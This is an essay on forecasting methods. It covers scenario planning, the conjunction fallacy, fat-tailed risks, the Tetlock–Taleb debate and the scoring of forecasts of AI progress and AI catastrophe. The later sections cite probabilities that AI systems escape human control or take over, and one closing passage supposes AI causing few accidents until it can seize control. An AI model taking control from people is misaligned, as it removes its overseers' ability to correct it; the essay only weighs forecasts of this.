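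This example shows that the company asked the wrong question, not that it should have avoided numbers. Its planners could have forecast what share of computing power would be in machines small enough for a desk. But someone first had to think of small machines as a threat, and scenarios can help with that. Van der Heijden, quoted in WikiEducator's *A brief history*, claimed that forecasting produces answers while scenario planning made people ask the crucial questions.

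### A story that cannot be wrong

Critics object that nobody can hold planners accountable for a scenario that has no probability attached. In 2020 RAND published four scenarios for China in 2050, called Triumphant, Ascendant, Stagnant and Imploding. Scoblic and Tetlock ask how these can guide policy when they cover rise, fall and everything in between. One of them will probably look roughly right in 2050, whatever happens.

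Defenders reply that scenarios aren't forecasts. Harvard Business Review (2013), for instance, held that scenario planning at Shell was never really about prediction. That is a fair answer to a complaint about accuracy, but managers still have to decide how much to spend on each possible future. Suppose that slowing the construction of refineries would save Shell $300 million if oil supplies were disrupted soon, and would cost it $100 million in lost sales if they weren't. Slowing down pays on average if

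300*p* > 100(1 − *p*),

which means that *p*, the chance of a disruption, must be above 25 per cent. Managers who choose by average gain and decide to slow down are acting as if the chance were higher than that, even if nobody says so. They can avoid the question only if one plan does best in every scenario.

Another objection is that adding detail makes a story more believable while making it less likely. If a scenario has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance once the previous ones have happened, the chance of the whole sequence is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

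The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman use the term "conjunction fallacy" for the mistake of rating a combination of events as more likely than one of its parts. In July 1982 they tested whether professionals make this mistake by questioning 115 people, most of them professional analysts, at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and relations would be suspended. The second probability can't be higher, because every case that includes both events also includes the suspension. They also asked about a pair of events involving oil, and gave 245 Canadian students a pair about floods.

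| Event in 1983 | Average estimate | Same event with a cause added | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of US–Soviet relations | 0.14% | Soviet invasion of Poland and suspension | 0.47% |
| 30 per cent fall in US oil consumption | 0.22% | Dramatic rise in oil prices and the same fall | 0.36% |
| North American flood that drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | Californian earthquake that causes such a flood | 3.1% |

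Adding a plausible cause more than tripled the estimate for the diplomatic break. Each person saw only one version, so nobody contradicted themselves, and the experiment can't show which estimate was more accurate. Mentioning Poland may have reminded people of a real danger that the other group had overlooked. Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and show that an outcome is possible, but thought them highly misleading as the main way to judge probabilities. Leaving out the odds doesn't avoid this problem, because managers may still form their own impression of how likely each story is.

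### How large a rare loss might be

Nassim Taleb, a former options trader and the author of *The Black Swan*, has a different objection to probability forecasts of yes-or-no events. Taleb (2019), in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs*, recalls a trader in one of his books who tells his boss that the market will probably rise, but has bet on a fall. The boss is angry, but the trader is consistent. If there is a 90 per cent chance of a 1 per cent rise and a 10 per cent chance of a 20 per cent fall, the average result is a loss of 1.1 per cent. Someone who forecast a 90 per cent chance of a rise would be perfectly calibrated but would lose money on average by buying.

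The gap is widest when very large events are not much rarer than moderately large ones, a pattern statisticians call a fat tail. In the usual model, the chance that a disaster exceeds size *K* is proportional to *K*^(−α), so a smaller α means a fatter tail. The average size of disasters that exceed *K* is then *K* × α/(α − 1).

| α | How much rarer a disaster of twice the size is | Average deaths in disasters that kill over 1,000 |
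|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 times | 1,500 |
| 2 | 4 times | 2,000 |
| 1.15 | 2.2 times | about 7,700 |
| 1 | 2 times | no finite average |

The world's population limits real death tolls, but when α is 1 or less, the average depends almost entirely on the few largest cases. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo (2020), in *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables*, cite estimates that α is below 1 for pandemics and wars. An accurate probability that a pandemic will kill more than 1,000 people is therefore of very little use to a government deciding how many deaths to prepare for. They called the use of forecasting tournaments for such risks a "masquerade" and recommended extreme value theory, which uses the largest events on record to estimate how quickly still larger ones become rarer. Dutch engineers similarly design dykes for extreme sea levels rather than average ones.

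Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), in *False Dichotomy Alert*, replied that the tournaments were never meant for that. The question writers chose events that they thought had a 10 to 90 per cent chance and would be settled soon. Tetlock and his colleagues argued that the two approaches are complementary. Better forecasters catch more real threats for the same number of false alarms, while Taleb wants governments to accept more false alarms to miss fewer catastrophes. They illustrated this with approximate curves based on tournament results.

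| Share of real threats caught | False alarms among harmless cases, superforecasters | False alarms, ordinary forecasters |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 16% | 31% |
| 84% | 50% | 67% |
| 99% | 90% | 96% |

The table also shows why rare events are hard to forecast. If one case in a thousand is a real threat, superforecasters would raise about 160 false alarms to have an even chance of catching it. Tetlock and colleagues conceded that their methods probably help less as events get rarer, and that nobody had tested their limits.

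Tetlock and colleagues objected that if planners refuse to judge how likely a disaster is, anyone with a frightening story can block a new technology. They gave genetically modified crops and the Large Hadron Collider as examples. Taleb, Bar-Yam and Cirillo had tried to prevent this by limiting their advice to dangers that multiply, as infections do, and by excluding "frivolous risk claims". Tetlock and colleagues answered that deciding which claims are frivolous still requires a judgement of probability.

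Taleb, Richman and colleagues (2023), in *The Probability Conflation*, denied that the approaches were complementary. They asked what practical difference it would make to raise the chance of a conflict in the South China Sea from 15 to 17 per cent. Often it would make none, but Tetlock and colleagues had a better example. In the autumn of 2019, early warning signs might have led a president to raise the chance of a pandemic from 1 to 10 per cent. Preparations that cost $10 billion and would prevent $500 billion of losses are worthwhile at any chance above 2 per cent, so that increase would justify them. Taleb could reply that the $500 billion is the least reliable figure here.

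As Taleb says, a decision depends on the size of a loss as well as its probability, and Tetlock and colleagues agree that forecasts of tail risks should cover the full range of outcomes. This is a poor argument for giving no numbers, because extreme value theory requires more of them.

### Questions attached to a scenario

Scoblic and Tetlock propose combining scenario planning with probability forecasting. Planners write scenarios for the distant future. For each scenario, they then choose a cluster of short-term questions whose answers would suggest whether it is coming true. Each question must pass the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Will I fall in love?" fails, but "Will I marry Jane Smith by this time next year?" passes.

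Their cluster for Triumphant China had three questions:

- Will China control Itu Aba, an island in the South China Sea held by Taiwan, on 31 December 2020?
- Will China's economy grow by more than 10 per cent in 2023?
- When will China's state broadcaster have a larger weekly audience in Africa than Voice of America?

Forecasters give probabilities and update them as news arrives. If they raised the chance of China taking the island from 10 to 20 per cent, the US Navy would want to know at once, but policymakers should not conclude from that change alone that China will triumph. If the forecasts for all three questions moved the same way, policymakers might reconsider their strategy.

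The growth question shows how an answer could change the odds of a scenario. Suppose analysts gave Triumphant China a 25 per cent chance. They also thought growth above 10 per cent in 2023 had a 20 per cent chance if China was on that path and 2 per cent if it wasn't. Had the economy grown that fast, the chance of the scenario would have risen to

(0.25 × 0.20) / (0.25 × 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.02) = 77%.

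Growth was only a little over 5 per cent, which lowers the chance from 25 to 21 per cent. Analysts learn little from the "no" because they expected it on either path. A better question would have an answer that was in doubt and differed between the scenarios.

Clusters of short-term questions let analysts score forecasts years before anyone knows how a scenario turned out. Analysts can't score the 20 and 2 per cent this way, because those figures depend on which path China was really on in 2023. A forecaster could have an excellent record on the short-term questions and still be wrong about what they imply for 2050. Scoblic and Tetlock proposed the method but did not test whether it improves long-range judgement.

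### Whether scenarios improve decisions

The evidence on scenario planning is thin, although 38 per cent of the thousand largest American companies said they used it by 1981. Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014), in *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, found only three earlier experiments, all with students. Using scenarios made business students less confident in their estimates in one experiment, but made psychology students more confident in another. In the third, Meissner and Wulf (2013) found that scenario planning made 252 management students less likely to be swayed by how a choice was worded. The students also rated their own decisions as better.

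Phadnis and colleagues ran workshops with transport executives and officials, who judged whether American agencies should make particular investments in roads, railways and ports over the next 30 years. After working with several scenarios, the experts changed 55 per cent of their judgements in one workshop and 70 per cent in another. Their average confidence barely moved, going from 81.1 to 81.4 per cent in the second workshop. They also came to prefer more flexible investments, which is sensible when the future is unclear.

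There was no control group, so some experts may have changed their minds simply because they had spent a day discussing the subject. Experts who had worked on a single scenario became keener on investments that did well in it. The organisers had assigned the scenarios largely at random, so an expert's advice on a real investment depended partly on which scenario they were given. Critics worry that vivid stories will sway people in this way, though seeing the other scenarios later in the day may have reduced the effect.

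Tetlock had found a related problem in the research for *Expert Political Judgment*. Experts who worked through detailed scenarios found so many of them believable that the probabilities they gave added up to well over 100 per cent. The effect was strongest among the open-minded experts he called foxes.

None of these studies followed decisions long enough to see whether they turned out well. Phadnis and colleagues cite a study that linked scenario planning to faster growth and higher profits, but strong companies may be more likely to use scenario planning. Companies may also use scenarios only for show. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of climate scenarios published by 24 large Australian companies. Many treated the scenarios as a "box-ticking" exercise, and only some could point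 to a resulting change in their investments or business.

Chermack and colleagues also describe how leaders at NASA's Johnson Space Center rejected scenarios that included commercial spaceflight in 2006, because many thought it unrealistic for private companies to carry people into space. SpaceX flew NASA astronauts to the International Space Station in 2020. According to a study led by someone who had worked at NASA for more than thirty years, the 2006 discussions still led the centre to form partnerships with industry. As with Wack's account of Shell, the evidence comes from an insider, and nobody can compare what happened with what would have happened without scenarios.

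## Forecasts of AI progress and AI catastrophe

Scenario planners can leave out probabilities, but when someone warns that AI could escape human control, journalists and politicians usually want to know how likely that is. In the autumn of 2026, people close to the technology gave their answers as a word, a minimum probability and a probability range.

Paul Christiano, who pioneered the training of AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. In September Evan Hubinger, a senior safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had written that AI could kill all humans, and Harford quotes his estimate of ">10% within the next decade". The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" would arrive before 2028. *Q3.5 Timelines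 Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks.

| Forecaster | Event | Deadline | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano | AI takeover | November 2029 | "High" |
| Hubinger | AI kills all humans | September 2036 | Above 10% |
| AI Futures Project | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks, if no substantial deliberate slowdown occurs | End of 2027 | 35–65% |

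### What would count against each forecast

Christiano gives a clear deadline but not a clear likelihood. "High risk" is even vaguer than "likely", because people judge a risk partly by how bad the loss would be. Many would call an operation high-risk if it killed one patient in 20. If no takeover has happened by November 2029, Christiano could truthfully say he had meant 10 or 20 per cent. In a 2023 post, *My views on "doom"*, he put the chance of an AI takeover at 22 per cent, and listeners can't tell from the word "high" how far his view has moved since. They might also disagree about whether a gradual takeover had happened.

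Hubinger's event is clearly defined, but if it happened nobody would be alive to score the forecast. If people are still here in 2036, a 10 per cent forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01. That outcome is only 1.11 times as likely under a rival forecast of 0.1 per cent (0.999 against 0.9), so someone who had found the two forecasts equally believable would then put 53 per cent on the rival.

Scoring only the cases in which people survive also removes the incentive to be honest. A forecaster who believes the chance of extinction is *q* and announces *p* can expect a total penalty of

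(1 − *q*) × *p*²,

because the other term, for the case where extinction happens, has dropped out. The penalty is smallest when *p* is zero, whatever the forecaster believes. The Brier score is no longer proper here, and a good record on extinction forecasts would be worthless.

Lifland and colleagues gave a definition, a date and numbers, so their forecast is the easiest to check. But ranges are generally hard to score, and theirs is an extreme case. It is centred on 50 per cent, and the average Brier score of its two ends is 0.27 whether or not the event happens. They were firmer about an earlier milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, which they all expect in 2027, again assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. This is roughly the point at which a company would rather rely solely on AI researchers than keep the world's best human researchers and have no AI. No company will face exactly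 that choice, so outsiders would have to guess which option it would prefer.

The condition could cause more trouble than the definition. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause or substantially slow its work, and if companies did, nobody could score the forecast. If they slowed a little, people would argue over whether the slowdown was "substantial".

### The case against giving a number

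The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the best-known objection in a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. Insurers can estimate the chance of a car crash from past crashes, and astronomers can calculate the chance of an asteroid strike from physics, but there are no past extinctions caused by AI and no comparable theory of it. Forecasters are left with personal judgement, and they can't build a track record on events this rare to show that their judgement is good.

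Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called a 10 per cent chance of AI doom "not unreasonable" but added that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". Harford, who reports the remark, suspects that people often exchange such figures as small talk, or to attract attention and build a reputation. He also worries that attention to AI will distract people from nuclear war and pandemics.

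A probability estimate can also spread by repetition. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, asked 241 language models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median answer was 10 per cent, and the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 3.5 to 15.8 per cent. Among 1,321 AI researchers who had earlier answered the same question, the median was 5 per cent and the middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 0 to 70 per cent. About 18 per cent of the models' explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters, and Kauk thinks the models were probably repeating what humans had written, in which case their agreement adds almost nothing to the evidence.

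These objections are strong against treating 10 per cent as a measurement, but weaker against treating it as a statement of belief, as Friedman and Zeckhauser proposed for intelligence analysts. They apply equally to "high risk", which rests on the same personal judgement but leaves listeners to guess the probability.

### What the numbers reveal

Numerical forecasts show how far people disagree. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 forecasters and AI specialists for *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried group gave a 20 per cent chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, and the sceptical group, mostly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. Both groups could have agreed that there was "a risk", but that wording would have hidden that one estimate was about 167 times the other.

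The participants then looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and would change their minds the most. Neither group moved far towards the other during the project, and they expected one of the best questions to close only about 5 per cent of the gap, or one percentage point out of 20. The groups were much closer on a broader set of harms over the next thousand years, giving 40 and 30 per cent, so much of their disagreement was about timing. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) later interviewed 24 people and produced 75 more questions meant to shift opinions about AI risk.

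Probabilities can also help officials decide if forecasters give them for more than one possible future. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, AI experts estimated the chance that an AI-related catastrophe will kill more than 10 per cent of the world's population by 2100. The median estimate was 2 per cent if AI progress is slow until 2030 and 10 per cent if it is rapid. Those two figures are more useful to an official considering limits on AI development than a single estimate of 5 per cent. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) similarly argues that decision makers need to know why an outcome is likely and what would change its chances.

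The gap between 2 and 10 per cent isn't necessarily the benefit of slowing down. Progress might be rapid because governments were already racing each other, and the race could be dangerous in itself.

### Grading AI 2027

A forecaster who publishes numbers can also revise them in public, as the AI Futures Project has done several times. In *AI 2027*, published in April, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described claims about the future as "often frustratingly vague" and wrote a dated scenario with many figures, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027.

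Readers could easily take this as a forecast that it would happen in 2027. The writers explained in November 2025 that 2027 had been their most likely single year, and that their median estimates were somewhat later. The most likely year can still be improbable. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 15 per cent chance and every other year less, there is an 85 per cent chance that the event happens in another year or not at all.

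*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) compared the AI 2027 scenario's predictions for 2025 with what happened. For each figure, it estimated the pace of actual progress relative to the scenario, where 1 meant on schedule and 0.5 meant half as fast.

| Prediction for 2025 | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
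| OpenAI's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| A company valued at $500 billion | June | October |

They judged that progress was moving at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. Averaging the individual predictions instead of the categories would have given 75 per cent, with a median of 84. They thought the lower figure was the better guide, though it made their forecasts look less accurate. In July 2026, with more data, they raised their estimate to about 75 per cent.

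One measure depended on which forecast they graded. The scenario included a graph of how long a coding task AI could complete, and the graph contained an error. Actual progress was 0.66 times as fast as the graph predicted, but 1.04 times as fast as in a typical run of the model the graph was supposed to be based on. They reported both figures, although most people grading their own forecasts would be tempted to report only the second.

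These grades measure speed and can't show whether the group was well calibrated, because the scenario didn't give a probability for each event. The group's later forecasts do give probabilities. In April 2026, Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead shortened their timelines slightly and admitted that their earlier method had "huge weaknesses" (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

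The November update was much larger. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, had estimated that Anthropic was progressing at about twice its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. Even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of a speed-up at least that large by November 2026 was less than 4 per cent. If we accept 1.7 as the outcome, that forecast has a Brier score of at least 0.92.

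The speed-up of about 1.7 is uncertain, though. It comes from taking 80 per cent of a doubling, or 2^0.8. METR said it would not be surprised by an overall speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times, which the same calculation converts to a range of 1.2 to 2.4. A speed-up of 1.2 would have been much less surprising under the model. The group changed its forecast mainly because of an estimate that contains a guess, but readers can see this because it published its old probability and its reason for the change.

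### Too slow about progress

Many other forecasts of AI have also been too cautious. Todd (2026) graded his own forecasts and those of several groups in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. He had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, a higher score than most forecasters expected. AI had reached 40 per cent by the end of 2025 and 94 per cent by September 2026. The outcomes of three of his five formal forecasts fell within his stated range, and the other two forecasts were much too slow.

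In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though Todd notes that formal validation could take several years. He had given AI a 7 per cent chance of solving one by the end of 2027, which gives him a Brier score of 0.86 if the solution holds up. He found that only company leaders had mostly been too optimistic, and only slightly.

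Grading forecasts before their deadlines exaggerates this pattern. A question about whether AI will reach a certain score by 2030 can resolve yes in 2026 if progress is fast, but it can't resolve no until 2030, so the early results include too many cases of fast progress. This can't explain all of Todd's evidence, because AI passed some forecasts for the end of 2026 a year early.

### The 2022 tournament on existential risk

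In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament to find out whether good short-term forecasters judge long-term risks better. Its 169 participants, superforecasters and specialists, answered 172 questions about AI, nuclear war, pandemics and climate change. In the institute's 2023 report, the median AI specialist gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38 per cent.

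The organisers also asked participants to predict what the other groups would say, because those predictions could be scored without waiting until 2100. People who are good at this tend to do well on short-range questions, but nobody knows whether the method identifies good long-range forecasters. It measures knowledge of other people's opinions, which could all be wrong.

When the Forecasting Research Institute published *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 questions had been settled. The table shows the average probability each group gave to the actual outcomes of four questions about AI.

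| Outcome | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a mathematics test | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a test of general knowledge | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups underestimated AI progress, but the specialists were closer every time. The same fast progress explains all four results, so they favour the specialists by much less than the roughly 65 to 1 they would if they were independent.

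The specialists' lead on AI did not extend to the other subjects. Both groups overestimated progress in green technology, the specialists by more. Specialists expected machines to remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and superforecasters expected 0.32 million, but the true figure was 0.01 million. Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and specialists answering in their own fields were almost equally accurate. Individuals in both groups did worse than simple rules that assumed no change or extended the current trend, as Tetlock's experts had.

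Accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk. This removes one argument for trusting the superforecasters' low estimates, but it doesn't support the specialists' high ones. The next large group of questions will be settled in 2030, when the institute can test whether skill over eight years is more informative than skill over two or three.

### AI systems as forecasters

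The Prediction Archive uses AI systems to grade pundits, but AI systems can also forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. ForecastBench includes questions about data, such as share prices, and questions about events listed on forecasting and betting sites. The leading system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the event questions.

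Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the comparison. The company sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has an interest in the answer, but its main objection is sound. Superforecasters made the human forecasts in 2024, largely alone and with little updating, although teamwork had improved accuracy in IARPA's tournament. The institute itself says the comparison becomes less reliable over time.

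Good Judgment also suspects models of copying market prices, because an older model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it was shown. Dominus (2026) checked 527 entrants in August and found that none had reliably beaten the price they were given. The superforecasters' median hadn't either, so the test can't easily show which of them forecast better than the market.

Metaculus avoids the old baseline by matching AI systems against its own professional forecasters each season. The table shows the average score of the ten best AI systems against the professionals, where zero is a tie and a negative number means the professionals won.

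| Season | AI team's score |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December, reports the summer result. The professionals' lead could easily be chance, though four of the ten professionals beat every individual AI system. The lack of a significant difference doesn't prove equality, and Metaculus's spring range of −4.87 to 2.37 leaves room for a real advantage on either side.

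These contests used questions that could be answered quickly, such as the spring Metaculus questions, which all concerned events that would be settled between January and May. Decisions about AI often depend on conditional questions, such as whether a law would make a disaster less likely. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI systems about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The Forecasting Research Institute is working on a new test. It is also testing forecasts of cause and effect with a computer strategy game that researchers can replay from the same point with one thing changed.

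Long-range forecasts are harder to test. Two AI forecasters asked by Astral Codex Ten, Alexander's blog, gave a 7 and an 8.8 per cent chance that the rate of colds would halve by 2040. A human superforecaster gave 5 to 10 per cent. The agreement is reassuring, but the question won't be settled for 14 years, and the forecasters may share the same mistake. The best human and AI forecasters seem to have shared one about AI itself. According to Alexander, in the summer of 2026 they gave only a 5 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year.

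### Starting with smaller disasters

The Forecasting Research Institute now uses AI systems to forecast AI disasters of different sizes. Its Automated AI Risk Outlook started in September 2026 with four leading models, which search the web and then give probabilities. The institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) reports the models' median probability that AI will cause a catastrophe that kills at least 10 per cent of the world's population, and compares it with the forecasts of the institute's expert panel.

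| Forecaster | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Expert panel | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |

The four models' forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 to 7.5 per cent. Harford gave the 2050 figure as under 5 per cent. According to the institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026), the models repeat their forecasts every week, so the number can change.

By Harford's account, the project also covers catastrophes that humanity would survive, starting at about a thousand deaths or a billion pounds. The models include illness and economic damage as well as deaths, and treat $220 billion of damage as equal to 100,000 deaths, or $2.2 million per death. On a similar question, the institute's expert panel gave a 62 per cent chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Superforecasters gave 70 per cent and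 the general public 35 per cent. To score these forecasts, someone will still have to decide whether AI caused a particular power cut or crash.

The probability people give for an AI catastrophe depends largely on how big an event they have in mind. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, over 30 times the panel's 0.3 per cent. MIT's definition of catastrophe included a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of privacy. Two people who say "catastrophe" may therefore be forecasting different events, and the collapse of privacy would be very hard to score.

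A forecaster's record on smaller losses could show whether they are generally too alarmed or too calm about AI, but using it to estimate the chance of the largest disaster is much harder. A disaster that kills ten per cent of the world's population, about 800 million people, is 800,000 times as large as one that kills a thousand. Under Taleb's fat-tail formula, the larger disaster is 800,000 times rarer if α is 1, but only about 900 times rarer if α is 0.5. Even that calculation assumes that an AI takeover would be a larger version of the same kind of accident. If AI systems caused few accidents until they were able to take control, a long record of small losses would be very weak evidence about the risk of a takeover.
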